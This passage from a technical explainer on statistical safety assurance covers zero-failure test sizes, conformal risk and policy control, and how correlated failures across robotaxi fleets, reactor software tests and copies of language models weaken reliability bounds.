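A zero-failure test needs the fewest episodes, but it can reject a good policy. A policy with p = 0.001 is well below the threshold of 0.0087, yet it completes 760 episodes without a failure only 47% of the time. If the maker allows one failure and keeps ε and δ the same, the test needs about 1,020 episodes, and the same policy passes 73% of the time. The extra 260 test days may be worthwhile if the alternative is to discard a good policy and start again.

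The maker has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If the maker plans a zero-failure test, sees a failure on day 700 and then switches to the longer test, a bad policy has two ways to pass, and δ no longer bounds its total chance of passing.

### Five test sizes for the same target

The combined bound uses only ε and δ. A maker who also knows how the test works, or who is willing to assume something about the candidates, can justify a much shorter test for the same target of 1%:

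| Method | Episodes without a failure | What stays at or below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Combined bound, even split | 1,054 | Chance of approval and then failure, for any procedure with this ε and δ |
| Combined bound, best split | 760 | The same |
| max(ε, δ) | 459 | The same chance, for any valid test on held-out data |
| Mean under a uniform prior | 98 | Chance of failure given that the policy passed, if every p was equally likely beforehand |
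| Direct bound | 37 | Chance of approval and then failure, for a zero-failure test |

The figure of 459 test episodes comes from the rule that a valid held-out test keeps the risk to at most the larger of ε and δ, so both can be 0.01. The figure of 37 comes from the maximum over p of p(1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a system with catastrophe probability p gets through n test episodes without a catastrophe and then has one in the next episode. That maximum is about 1/(e(n + 1)).

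The 98 differs from the other figures because it concerns a policy that has already passed. If all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, the average of p after n episodes without a failure is 1/(n + 2), which is exactly 1% when n = 98. This result depends on the prior. If every candidate the maker can produce has p = 0.02, about 14% of them complete 98 episodes without a failure, and those candidates still fail in 2% of episodes afterward.

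The smallest number, 37 days, is enough if the only concern is the chance that this one test approves the policy and the next day goes wrong. But a policy that fails on 2.6% of days has a 37% chance of passing all 37 days and being approved, and the patient would then have nine or ten emergencies in a year of daily use. The direct bound stays below 1% only because it also includes the 63% of cases in which the policy is rejected and nobody uses it.

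We can compare the rows by the failure rate each test rules out with 95% confidence, which is 7.8% for 37 episodes, 3.0% for 98, 0.65% for 459, 0.39% for 760 and 0.28% for 1,054. A maker who intends to sell the calculator should therefore choose ε based on the failure rate that would be tolerable in long use, even though a much shorter test would meet the single-day target.

### A target of one in a million

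For r = 10⁻⁶, the best split is δ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ and ε ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁷, which requires about 18 million test episodes without a failure. An even split requires 29 million, the max(ε, δ) rule about 14 million, the mean under a uniform prior just under a million, and the direct bound about 368,000.

With one episode a day, 18 million episodes are about 48,000 years of use by one patient, or one year of use by 48,000 patients. A manufacturer might collect that much experience after a product has been on the market for a while, but not before release. If the test episodes are real, a dangerous policy fails the test by causing the catastrophe. This is bad if the catastrophe kills one patient, and it makes the test pointless if the catastrophe could happen only once.

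The developer could instead use a simulator, which can run 18 million episodes quickly and harms nobody. But, as with the pump that might use different units, the result carries over to real use only if the developer's doubt about the simulator is also far below one in a million. It is hard to imagine having so little doubt about a simulation of human metabolism.

Engineers have dealt with such targets for decades. Bishop and colleagues mention requirements of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some flight-critical aircraft systems and 10⁻¹² per hour for some railway signalling. They suspect that nobody will ever be able to make a convincing claim of high confidence in such figures. By the same arithmetic, testing alone would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years, to support 10⁻⁹ per hour with 99% confidence.

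Testing can support more modest targets. After the Sizewell B reactor was licensed, engineers extensively tested its protection software under conditions that represented real operation, and according to Bishop and colleagues the results supported the 10⁻³ claim with high confidence. Supporting that claim at the 99% level takes about 4,600 demands. The test demands must also occur as often as they would in operation, and the testers must notice every failure.

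Testing alone can therefore support a failure probability of one in a thousand, or perhaps one in a hundred thousand if episodes are easy to run. For lower probabilities, most of the support has to come from something other than testing, such as an independent backup or an argument that the system cannot fail in a particular way. Changing the split between ε and δ will not make testing sufficient, because the best split reduces the number of test episodes by only about 40% compared with an even one.

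### Controlling the average directly

A user who only wants the average risk to stay below r doesn't need ε or δ. Conformal risk control chooses the policy's level of caution to keep the average risk below r. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which extends split conformal prediction from prediction errors to other losses.

Suppose the calculator multiplies every dose by a safety factor between 0 and 1, and a simulator can replay each of n recorded days at every factor. A smaller factor means less insulin, so it never causes an emergency on a day when a larger factor would not. The method works as follows:

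1. For each factor, add up the losses over the n calibration days. With an indicator cost, this is the number of days with an emergency.
2. Add B, the largest loss a day can have, to stand for the day that has not happened yet.
3. Divide by n + 1.
4. Choose the least cautious factor for which the result is at most r.

With r = 0.01 and B = 1, a sample of 999 days allows nine emergencies, because (9 + 1)/1,000 = 0.01, and a sample of 99 days allows none. With fewer than 99 days, the result is above 0.01 even if there were no emergencies, so the method uses the most cautious factor, which is assumed to be safe. In general, the method needs at least B/r − 1 calibration episodes to choose any other factor.

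The proof adds the next day to the calibration set. If someone knew that day's losses too, they could choose the ideal factor, which is the least cautious one for which the average loss over all n + 1 days is at most r. This factor doesn't depend on the order of the days, and each of the n + 1 days is equally likely to come last. So the expected loss on the last day, at the ideal factor, is the average over all of them, which is at most r. The real method replaces the unknown loss with B, the largest possible loss, so it always chooses a factor at least as cautious as the ideal one. Since more caution never increases the loss, the real method's expected loss is also at most r.

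The expected loss is also close to the target. For independent days and losses that vary smoothly enough with the setting, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it is at least r − 2B/(n + 1). In one of their experiments, a program marked the pixels of a medical image that might belong to a polyp in the gut, and the loss was the share of the polyp that it missed. With a target of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the loss exceeded 10% in almost half of the splits, which the guarantee allows because it limits only the average.

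The setting can be almost anything that adjusts how cautious the decisions are. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a paper on building controllers from plain-language requirements, describes the method for any family of decision rules ordered by how conservative they are.

#### When more caution can make things worse

The proof fails if a more cautious setting can have a higher loss. Suppose a program answers a medical question with four claims, one of them false, and then deletes the claims it is least sure of. If it deletes two true claims, the share of false claims rises from 25% to 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses like this, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

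One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative, because each question has its worst case at a different setting. Averaging the loss over all questions first, then taking the worst average over the same settings, gives a lower curve, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out, but the original paper gave no finite-sample guarantee for that version.

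*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee that depends on *stability*, meaning how little the risk changes when one data point is added or removed. The bound becomes r plus a term for instability. If the only assumption about the loss is that it is zero at the most cautious setting, this term shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 calibration episodes and 101 possible settings, the term is 0.025, so a user who wanted a risk of 1% would get a guarantee of 3.5%. The term is much smaller for better-behaved losses, but the general-purpose guarantee is too weak for rare catastrophes.

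### Conformal Policy Control

In many problems, no setting makes an individual action safer. A designer can't make an unmanufacturable protein manufacturable, but can change how often the program proposes such proteins. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) therefore apply the setting to the policy. They start with a safe policy, whose average loss is already at most r, and an *optimized policy*, trained to perform well but whose safety is unknown. The method finds a mixture of the two that is as close to the optimized policy as the data allow.

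In a small example, each episode is one dose, either cautious or bold. The safe policy gives the bold dose 10% of the time and the optimized policy 80% of the time. The cautious dose leads to an emergency in 0.1% of episodes and the bold one in 2%, though nobody knows these rates. The safe policy's risk is therefore 0.29% and the optimized policy's is 1.62%, compared with a target of 1%.

1. *Collect data from the safe policy.* Run it, record each action and whether an emergency followed, and set part of the data aside for calibration. The rest can help to train the optimized policy.

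2. *Cap the likelihood ratio.* For each action, take the optimized policy's probability, but no more than β times the safe policy's probability, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1.8, the cautious dose keeps its 0.2, and the bold dose drops from 0.8 to 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. After rescaling, the bold dose has probability 0.18/0.38, or 47%. At β = 0.2 the result is the safe policy, and at β = 8 it is the optimized one.

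3. *Calibrate the cap.* Start with the smallest β and increase it. At each value, use importance sampling to reweight the recorded losses for the capped policy. At β = 1.8, a recorded bold dose counts 4.7 times and a cautious one 0.58 times. Then add an imaginary next episode with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. Stop when the weighted average exceeds r, and keep the last β before that.

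4. *Sample by rejection.* In use, draw an action from the optimized policy and accept it with probability β times the safe policy's probability divided by the optimized policy's, or with certainty if that is above 1. Otherwise draw again. At β = 1.8, the program accepts every cautious dose and 22.5% of the bold ones, which produces the 47% from step 2. If β is small, it is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and reject some of its actions instead.

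In this example the true risk reaches 1% at β = 1.8. With limited data the method will usually stop earlier, because of the imaginary episode. When the largest weight is 4.7, that episode alone keeps the weighted average above 1% until there are about 470 calibration episodes, even if none contains an emergency. Conformal risk control needed 99 episodes. The method needs more data from the safe policy as the new policy moves further from it.

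The cap also helps when the danger lies in unfamiliar actions. If the safe policy never takes an action, the cap on that action's probability is β times zero, so the capped policy never takes it either.

#### What the theorem requires

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

r + max(r, B − r) · s

where s measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration episode takes the place of another. With B = 1 and r = 0.01, an average change of 1% raises the bound from 1% to almost 2%. For r = 10⁻⁶, the average change would have to be below one part in a million just to keep the bound under two in a million.

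The theorem also assumes that the safe policy meets the target. A user who knows little can choose a loose target that any reasonable baseline would meet, so Prinster and colleagues say the assumption is weaker than it sounds. But this doesn't help someone who needs a strict target. For a target of one catastrophe in a million episodes, the user would first have to show that the existing policy fails less often than that, which is the problem the 18 million tests were meant to solve.

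The exact weights in the theorem involve every possible ordering of the data, which is too much to compute. The experiments use approximations, such as estimating the largest weight from a sample of actions, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiments.

#### Three experiments

The first experiment tests a related method, for losses that can rise as the method becomes more cautious, rather than the policy cap. The researchers split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions into individual claims and deleted those in which the model had least confidence. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. The method starts from the strictest cut-off and relaxes it until the estimated loss would exceed the target. The share of false claims, averaged over 25 random data splits, stayed at or below the target for 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%. The method also kept at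 least as many true claims as the two methods it was compared with, and often many more. One of these used the worst-case loss for each question. The other, Learn Then Test, gives a high-confidence guarantee, so the comparison shows how many true claims are lost in practice to get that stronger guarantee.

The second experiment uses the policy cap itself, in *active learning*, where a program chooses which data to collect next. The program tended to choose records whose predictions were uncertain, which were also the most likely to break an artificial constraint. On three datasets, about robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, the cap held violations at the target of 20% while the program's predictions improved. In some cases the predictions became more accurate than without the cap.

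In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test that imitates protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept this rate under control. With targets above 60%, the model also found slightly better sequences than it did without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

These results are encouraging for failures that are frequent but do little harm. A 20% or 60% rate of useless proposals only reduces efficiency, and none of the three experiments has a failure rate nearly as low as those that matter for a catastrophe.

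### High confidence or a low average

Prinster and colleagues compare their guarantee, which holds on average, with the Seldonian one, which holds with high confidence, and conclude that neither is always better. High-confidence bounds protect against an unlucky draw of the data but are more conservative than average bounds, which allow occasional violations. Prinster and colleagues consider the average the natural choice for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population.

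A large population averages out the differences between patients and between days, but it doesn't average out the randomness in the calibration data if the maker calibrates only once. Suppose the maker calibrates the safety factor on 99 days with no emergencies, as r = 0.01 requires, and the failure probability follows the exact conformal distribution. The failure probability then has a 37% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above 3%. If a million patients use the same factor, there is a 5% chance of more than about 30,000 emergencies a day, compared with an average of 10,000. If a thousand clinics each calibrated on their own data instead, their combined rate would be close to 1% or below, though some clinics would have much higher rates than others.

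So a user should prefer a high-confidence guarantee when one policy will run for a long time or in many copies, and when a bad policy would be hard to withdraw. The extra test episodes are then run only once, and all later use benefits from them. An average guarantee makes more sense when data are scarce, when single failures are tolerable, or when the system recalibrates so often that no single draw of the data matters for long. Schildbach and colleagues study a controller that recalibrates at every step. Its guarantee at each step is only an average, but they prove that, with probability 1, the long-run share of steps that break the limit is at most the target.

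An average guarantee implies some high-confidence guarantees. By Markov's inequality, if the average failure probability is at most r, the chance that a policy's failure probability exceeds v is at most r/v. For r = 0.01 and v = 0.1, there is at most a 10% chance that the policy fails in more than 10% of episodes. A user who needs a stronger guarantee has to test for it.

A Seldonian algorithm certifies a policy or returns No Solution Found, while Conformal Policy Control can restrain an overly dangerous policy until its average risk is acceptable. A developer can use both by first capping the optimized policy, then keeping the cap fixed and running a zero-failure test on the capped policy with new episodes. The test doesn't depend on the stability term or the approximate weights, and the cap makes the policy more likely to pass.

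## Correlated episodes, in use and in testing

A zero-failure test of 4,603 episodes gives ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, so the combined bound for the next episode is 0.01099. But most policies run for far more than one episode. Suppose a taxi company approves a driving program with these numbers and installs it in 100 cars. An episode is one car's day on the road, and the catastrophe is a fatal crash. The company wants to know how likely it is that at least one car has a fatal crash tomorrow, and how likely that many do.

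Both depend on what the cars have in common. They all run the same program, so a bad program is bad in every car. They may also meet the same storm, network failure or hacker on the same day. Separately, if the test episodes had something in common, δ may be much larger than 0.01.

If δ is valid and each car-day comes from the same distribution as the test episodes, the chance of a crash in any one car-day, judged in advance, is still at most 0.01099. The bound is derived for one episode at a time, so correlation between episodes doesn't affect it. Expected values add even when episodes are correlated, so the expected number of crashes in 100 car-days is at most 1.099. However, that average could come from one or two crashes on most days or from a 1% chance that every car crashes at once.

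### One policy, many episodes

Suppose for now that the cars share only the program, so their days are independent for any given program. In the worst case that ε and δ allow, the program always fails with probability δ and otherwise has p = ε. The chance of at least one catastrophe in N episodes is then

δ + (1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ)

For N = 100 this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0952, or about 0.104. This is the highest figure consistent with the guarantee, because the chance of at least one catastrophe rises with p, and p is already at its maximum under the guarantee.

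A tempting shortcut is to give each episode a 0.01099 chance of failure and treat them all as independent. The results are very different:

| Crashes in 100 car-days | One shared program, worst case | Independent, at 0.01099 each |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.4% | 67% |
| At least 2 | 1.5% | 30% |
| At least 5 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| At least 10 | 1.0% | 0.00002% |
| All 100 | 1.0% | practically zero |
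| Expected number | 1.099 | 1.099 |

The right-hand column would be the worst case if 100 companies each tested their own program on their own data. Some would probably have a crash, but it would take 100 separate pieces of bad luck for all of them to have one, whereas one piece is enough if they all use the same program.

The same thing happens with just two episodes. The chance that two particular cars both crash is about 0.01 in the worst case, whereas treating the crashes as independent would give 0.01099 × 0.01099, or about 0.00012. Once one car has crashed, the chance that the next one also crashes is 0.01/0.01099, or about 91%, because a crash is much more likely to come from a program that always fails than from one that fails once in a thousand days.

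This makes it valuable to stop after the first failure. If the company ran the 100 episodes one after another and withdrew the program at the first crash, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1.099 to 0.104. If all 100 cars went out on the same morning, the company would have no chance to stop. Releasing a program to a few cars first therefore protects against a bad approval, even though it leaves ε and δ unchanged.

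For a program that has passed a valid zero-failure test, the worst case is much too pessimistic, because a program that always crashes could not have passed. The chance that a program passes 4,603 independent test episodes and then crashes at least once in 100 more is at most 0.8%, whatever its p, and the chance that it passes and then crashes in all 100 is practically zero. So if a whole fleet does fail together, the likely cause is that the test left something out or that its episodes were not independent, rather than bad luck in the test.

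A company that knows only ε and δ, and wants the chance of any crash in N episodes to stay below r, needs δ + Nε to be at most about r. Only ε has to shrink as N grows, because there is still only one approval that could be wrong. The number of test episodes grows in proportion to N, so for r = 1% the company needs about 76,000 test episodes for 100 car-days, compared with 760 for one.

### Averages and Jensen's inequality

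*Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) explains why the shortcut overstates the chance of any failure. The chance of getting through N episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, whose graph against p is convex, meaning it bends upward. *Jensen's inequality* states that for a convex curve, the average height over several points is at least the height at the average point.

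Suppose half of all programs are perfect and half have p = 0.02. The average p is 0.01, and a program with exactly that p has a 37% chance of getting through 100 episodes. But the perfect programs always get through and the others do so 13% of the time, so a randomly chosen program has a 57% chance. Treating the average p as the true p therefore underestimates the chance of survival.

The chance that all N episodes fail is pᴺ, which is also convex, so using the average p underestimates this risk. For numbers of failures in between, the curves are neither convex nor concave over the whole range, and Strigini and Wright find that the average gives no general bound in either direction. In the table, using the average is too pessimistic for "at least 2" and too optimistic for "at least 5".

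If we know only the average failure probability, q, the chance of surviving all N episodes can be anywhere from (1 − q)ᴺ to 1 − q. The lower limit applies when every program has p = q, and the upper one when a fraction q of programs always fail and the rest never do. For q = 0.01099 and N = 100, the range is from 33% to 98.9%.

#### Conservative and attainable bounds

Bishop and colleagues warn that it would be incorrect to estimate the chance of surviving m future demands by substituting the combined bound for p in (1 − p)ᵐ. They advise instead finding the distribution of p that makes survival least likely.

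A bound is *conservative* if the true value cannot be worse, and *attainable* if some case that fits everything we know reaches it. By Jensen's inequality, the shortcut's 67% is a conservative bound on the chance of at least one crash. But it is not attainable, because reaching it would require every approved program to have p = 0.01099, and under the guarantee p exceeds 0.001 in at most 1% of repetitions. The 10.4% is both conservative and attainable.

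The shortcut that Bishop and colleagues reject therefore understates the chance of survival, which is wasteful but not dangerous. Before there is any test evidence, the distribution they tell us to look for is the familiar one, in which p is either ε or 1. The shortcut is dangerous when someone uses it to dismiss mass failure, because it treats what could be a 1% chance as practically zero.

#### When an uncertain system is the better choice

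The upper limit leads Strigini and Wright to the odd conclusion that a system with a higher average probability of failure per demand, p, can be safer over its lifetime if a single failure is as bad as many. A system known to have p = 0.0001 has a 90.5% chance of completing 1,000 demands without failure. A second system has an average p of 0.01, which is 100 times higher, but it almost certainly either never fails or always fails, so its chance of completing the same 1,000 demands without failure is about 99%.

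The effect also occurs with less extreme distributions. In another of their examples, one system has an average p of 0.1 with a wide spread, and the other has an average of 0.05 with a narrow one. Beyond 32 demands, the first system is more likely to have survived.

If an assessor widens an expert's range of uncertainty but keeps the same average, the prediction of survival becomes more optimistic, even though widening the range is commonly seen as cautious. Strigini and Wright suggest that, in this setting, an overconfident expert may be less dangerous than an underconfident one.

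They say explicitly that all this applies when the first failure ends the system's life, either because it destroys the system or because engineers then change the design in every copy. It does not apply to 100 cars that leave the depot together. A fleet whose cars will either all work or all crash has the highest chance of no crashes and also the highest chance of 100. Whether the company should prefer such a fleet depends on whether 100 crashes are more than 100 times as bad as one, as they would be if they destroyed the company or the public's trust in driverless cars.

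The average is also an unsafe substitute when several uncertain systems have to work together. If the company installs a second copy of the program as a backup, the chance that both fail could again be 0.01, because if the program is bad, both copies are bad. Multiplying 0.01099 by 0.01099 would put that chance at only 0.00012.

### Shared shocks

Cars that run a good program can still fail together if something hits them all at once. The *union bound* covers this case. It states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances, however they are connected. With a correctly approved program, each of N episodes fails with probability at most ε, so the chance of any failure is at most Nε. Adding the chance of a wrong approval gives

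δ + (1 − δ)Nε

which is 0.109 for the company's 100 cars, barely more than the 0.104 for independent days. The order of the steps matters. Applying the union bound directly to 0.01099 would give 1.099, which is useless, because it counts the same wrong approval 100 times.

The chance of any failure reaches this limit when crashes never coincide. A shared shock lowers that chance by making crashes coincide. Suppose the program is safe except during a kind of network failure that happens on 0.1% of days and makes every car crash. Each car-day still has p = 0.001, so the program meets the threshold. The chance of any crash tomorrow is only 0.1%, compared with 9.5% if the car-days were independent, but all 100 cars would crash together.

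Under a correctly approved program, the expected number of failures is at most Nε, so by Markov's inequality the chance of k or more failures is at most Nε/k. The chance that at least 50 of the 100 cars crash is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002, or about 1.2%. The chance that all 100 crash is at most 1.099%, which equals the combined bound.

Most of these figures still come from δ, which is easy to reduce. With three times as many test episodes, the company could lower δ to one in a million. That would nearly rule out a mass failure caused by a wrong approval, but a shock like the network failure could still make all 100 cars crash with probability 0.001. Testing more single car-days with the same threshold can't lower that probability, because ε limits how often each car fails, not whether the cars fail on the same day.

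To bound the chance of a mass failure, the company can redefine the episode as one day of the whole fleet, with a cost of 1 if, say, ten or more cars crash. But a zero-failure test with the same ε and δ would require 4,603 fleet-days, or more than 12 years. A simulator could produce them faster. The test would be valid only if the simulator included the shocks that can make many cars crash on the same day.

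Vehicles in a fleet can fail together. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) relays a report from the traffic police in Wuhan, China, that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic on the night of 31 March, some with passengers locked inside for up to 90 minutes. Independent faults would practically never stop that many cars at once. The shared condition can also lie outside the software. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. A company that counted stalled cars as failures would have been badly wrong to treat them as independent, although neither event was a mass crash.

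An attacker is a worse problem than a shock such as a storm, because the bounds for shocks assume that tomorrow's episodes come from the distribution the company tested. Someone who finds a pattern of road markings that makes the program swerve can paint it wherever the cars go. A program that fails on 0.1% of ordinary days might then fail on every attacked one, and even the bound for a single episode no longer holds. The company would need either a test that includes attacks as effective as the real ones or a separate limit on how often attackers succeed.

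### Copies of one model

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a developer can run one trained model in millions of conversations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that deployments with the same model, data or infrastructure may share vulnerabilities, though the consequences depend on each deployment's safeguards.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how strongly copies of a model fail together. In their main experiment of 18,000 tasks, one AI agent passed its work to another, and fixed rules decided whether each had failed. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one did. If the two copies fail equally often, the second fails about 95% of the time when the first does. Such a copy would be almost useless as a backup. If a model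 fails on 1% of tasks, the chance that both it and the copy fail would be about 0.95%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

Shared weaknesses may not explain all of this. Some tasks are hard for any model, and the second agent may have failed because it received bad work from the first. But replacing one copy with a different model weakened the connection in all six comparisons, so sharing a model seems to explain part of it. Using a model from another company didn't weaken the connection significantly further. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites a consistent finding, that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. A developer who wants independent backups therefore has to measure how often they fail together, and can't assume that models from different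 companies fail independently.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also looked for a guarantee that doesn't assume independence. For a chain of agents that all have to succeed, the union bound gives no guarantee once the agents' average failure rate reaches one divided by the number of agents. For example, four agents that each fail 25% of the time reach this limit.

The method measures how often agents fail together as well as how often each one fails. With two agents, the chance that either fails is the sum of their failure rates minus the rate at which both fail. If each fails on 1% of tasks and both fail on 0.9%, the chance that either fails is 1.1%, compared with 2% from the union bound. For longer chains, the method finds the lowest success rate consistent with the measured rates, allowing for sampling error. On a chain of four agents, it guaranteed a success rate of at least 25% using ten measured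 rates and at least 41% using fourteen.

They advise against the usual alternative, fitting a standard statistical model of the connections. If the model has the wrong form, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong answer, until it eventually excludes the truth with no warning in the output.

### When the test episodes are connected

So far, δ has really been 0.01. Suppose the taxi company collected its test data by running 100 cars for 46 days without a crash. That makes 4,600 car-days, enough for about 99% confidence that p is at most 0.001 if they are independent. But suppose each day's weather and traffic decide the result for every car, so that on any given day either all of them crash or none does. The company then has 46 independent results, not 4,600. A program with p = 0.001 passes with probability

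0.999⁴⁶ ≈ 0.955

The confidence is therefore 4.5%, δ is 0.955 instead of 0.01, and the combined bound rises from about 1.1% to 95.5%.

The same evidence can still support a weaker claim. Forty-six independent days without a crash give 99% confidence that p is at most 9.5%. The chance that a program passes this test and then crashes on one particular later day is at most 0.8%, because a very dangerous program would probably have crashed during the test. With 4,600 independent episodes, the 0.8% bound would be about a hundredth as large.

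A company that doesn't know how strongly the cars' results are connected within a day can still get a valid δ by counting days. The first car alone crashes with probability p, so the chance of a day without a crash is at most 1 − p. If the days are independent, the chance of passing the test is at most (1 − p) raised to the number of days. The usual formula for the size of a zero-failure test then gives the number of days needed, which is 4,603 for the company's original ε and δ. Similarly, a developer who tests a language model on 100 small variations of each of 46 questions should count 46 test episodes unless there is evidence that the variations fail independently.

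#### Failures that come in runs

Test episodes don't always divide neatly into blocks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects several reasons why software failures may come in runs. A program's inputs often change gradually, so once they enter a range that the program handles badly, they tend to stay there for a while. One failure can corrupt the program's memory and cause more failures. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather. Independence is more plausible for a system that acts only rarely and resets between demands.

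They describe such runs with a model named after the statistician Jerome Klotz. It has two numbers: the failure probability p, and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals p, the episodes are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ), and the runs are rarer, so that the overall failure rate is still p. The chance of n successes in a row is

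(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

For p = 0.001 and 4,600 test episodes, this gives:

| λ | Average run of failures | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 episode | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 episodes | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10 episodes | 63% |
| 0.99 | 100 episodes | 95% |
| 1 | endless | 99.9% |

Even a tendency for failures to come in pairs raises δ tenfold. The company can't estimate λ from a record without failures, because such a record contains no runs of failures.

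### Building doubt about independence into the bound

An assessor may be fairly confident, but not certain, that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes that doubt in the calculation. The assessor starts with beliefs about p, a probability φ that failures come in runs, and a probability that they tend to alternate with successes. The method then finds the lowest confidence, consistent with those beliefs and the test results, that p is within a given limit.

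Their example is a protection system like the one at the Sizewell B reactor, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴). They try three sets of starting beliefs, which give 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system meets the limit, and allow a 5% chance for each kind of connection. Under independence, confidence climbs towards 100% as failure-free tests accumulate. With the 5% doubts, it follows nearly the same path at first, then peaks and falls towards zero.

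Counterintuitively, good results can reduce confidence, because even a very good system with p above zero will eventually fail if the tests are independent, so an extremely long record without failures is improbable for it. But a system with λ = 1 and p just above 10⁻⁴ passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999. As the record grows, this explanation becomes more probable relative to all the others, however unlikely it seemed at the start. The possibility that failures alternate with successes makes almost no difference, because a record without failures is evidence against it.

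The picture improves if the system might be perfect, since a perfect system can explain any clean record. In a reactor example in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor is initially 70% confident that the software has no faults. Confidence in the 10⁻⁴ limit then never falls, but it levels off at

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

where θ is the initial confidence in perfection and b is the limit on p. With θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.05, the ceiling is 93.3%, however many tests the system passes. To get 99% confidence from any amount of testing, the assessor would have to start with φ below about 0.7%. If φ takes up the whole remaining 30%, confidence stays at about 70% and testing achieves nothing.

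For a fixed number of tests, a small doubt about independence may weaken the bound on p slightly or greatly. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is sure the tests are independent and thinks the system may be perfect can be 99% confident that p is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor instead believes p can be no lower than 10⁻⁵, the bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. But if this second assessor starts with even a 0.35% belief that failures come in runs, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,100 times as high. It rises so much because a system with p = 10⁻⁵ has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while one with p = 0.1 and λ = 1 has a 90% chance of passing them all.

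More testing of the same kind doesn't resolve this. The assessor needs other evidence that outcomes don't come in runs, for example from resetting the system between tests and drawing each test separately. A few failures can also help. If a system fails once and then succeeds thousands of times, λ can't be 1, and confidence can eventually approach 100%. But each failure makes the required test much longer, and consecutive failures lengthen it more than isolated ones.

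These are worst cases over what the assessor has not ruled out, so low confidence doesn't mean that the system is probably bad. Nor does it necessarily mean that the next episode is dangerous. In the Klotz model, a system with λ = 1 that has succeeded once will keep succeeding as long as the same sequence continues. Its p matters when a new sequence starts, for example when the taxi company takes its program to another city. Salako and Zhao suggest also studying the chance of future operation without failures, since the same doubts may affect it differently.

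## Revising the bound for doubtful assumptions and for failure-free use

Because δ covers only bad luck in the test, it leaves out doubts about whether the episodes are independent, whether the failure detector catches every catastrophe, whether the test episodes match real ones, and whether the calculation is correct.

Let a be the total probability that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Nothing limits the risk in that case, so the bound has to allow for a catastrophe every time, as it does for a wrong approval. The risk is then at most

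a + (1 − a)(ε + δ − εδ) ≤ ε + δ + a

With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a = 0.05, the bound rises from 1.1% to 6.0%, and most of it now comes from a. Running more test episodes of the same kind lowers ε and δ but not a. Suppose the maker of the insulin calculator has a target of 1% and puts a at 0.5%. Then ε and δ can total at most 0.5%, which takes about 1,700 test days without an emergency, compared with 760 if a were zero. If a is 1%, it uses up the whole target, and no number of test days is enough.

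A known flaw is easier to handle than a suspected one. If the detector catches a share s of catastrophes, the test detects failures with probability only sp, so passing it supports p ≤ ε/s with the same confidence. If the detector catches half of all catastrophes, the threshold doubles to 2ε. The maker can account for known flaws by adjusting ε this way and keep a for flaws that may or may not exist. Since a is a judgment about one test, the new bound is a degree of belief, even if δ alone was a long-run frequency.

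### When a report puts the risk at one in a billion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to scientific reports about disasters. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and S for the event that the argument is sound. Then

Pr(X) = Pr(X given S) · Pr(S) + Pr(X given not S) · Pr(not S)

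In their example, the argument looks solid but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed. The bound ε + δ + a is higher, just over one in a thousand here, because it sets Pr(X given not S) to 1.

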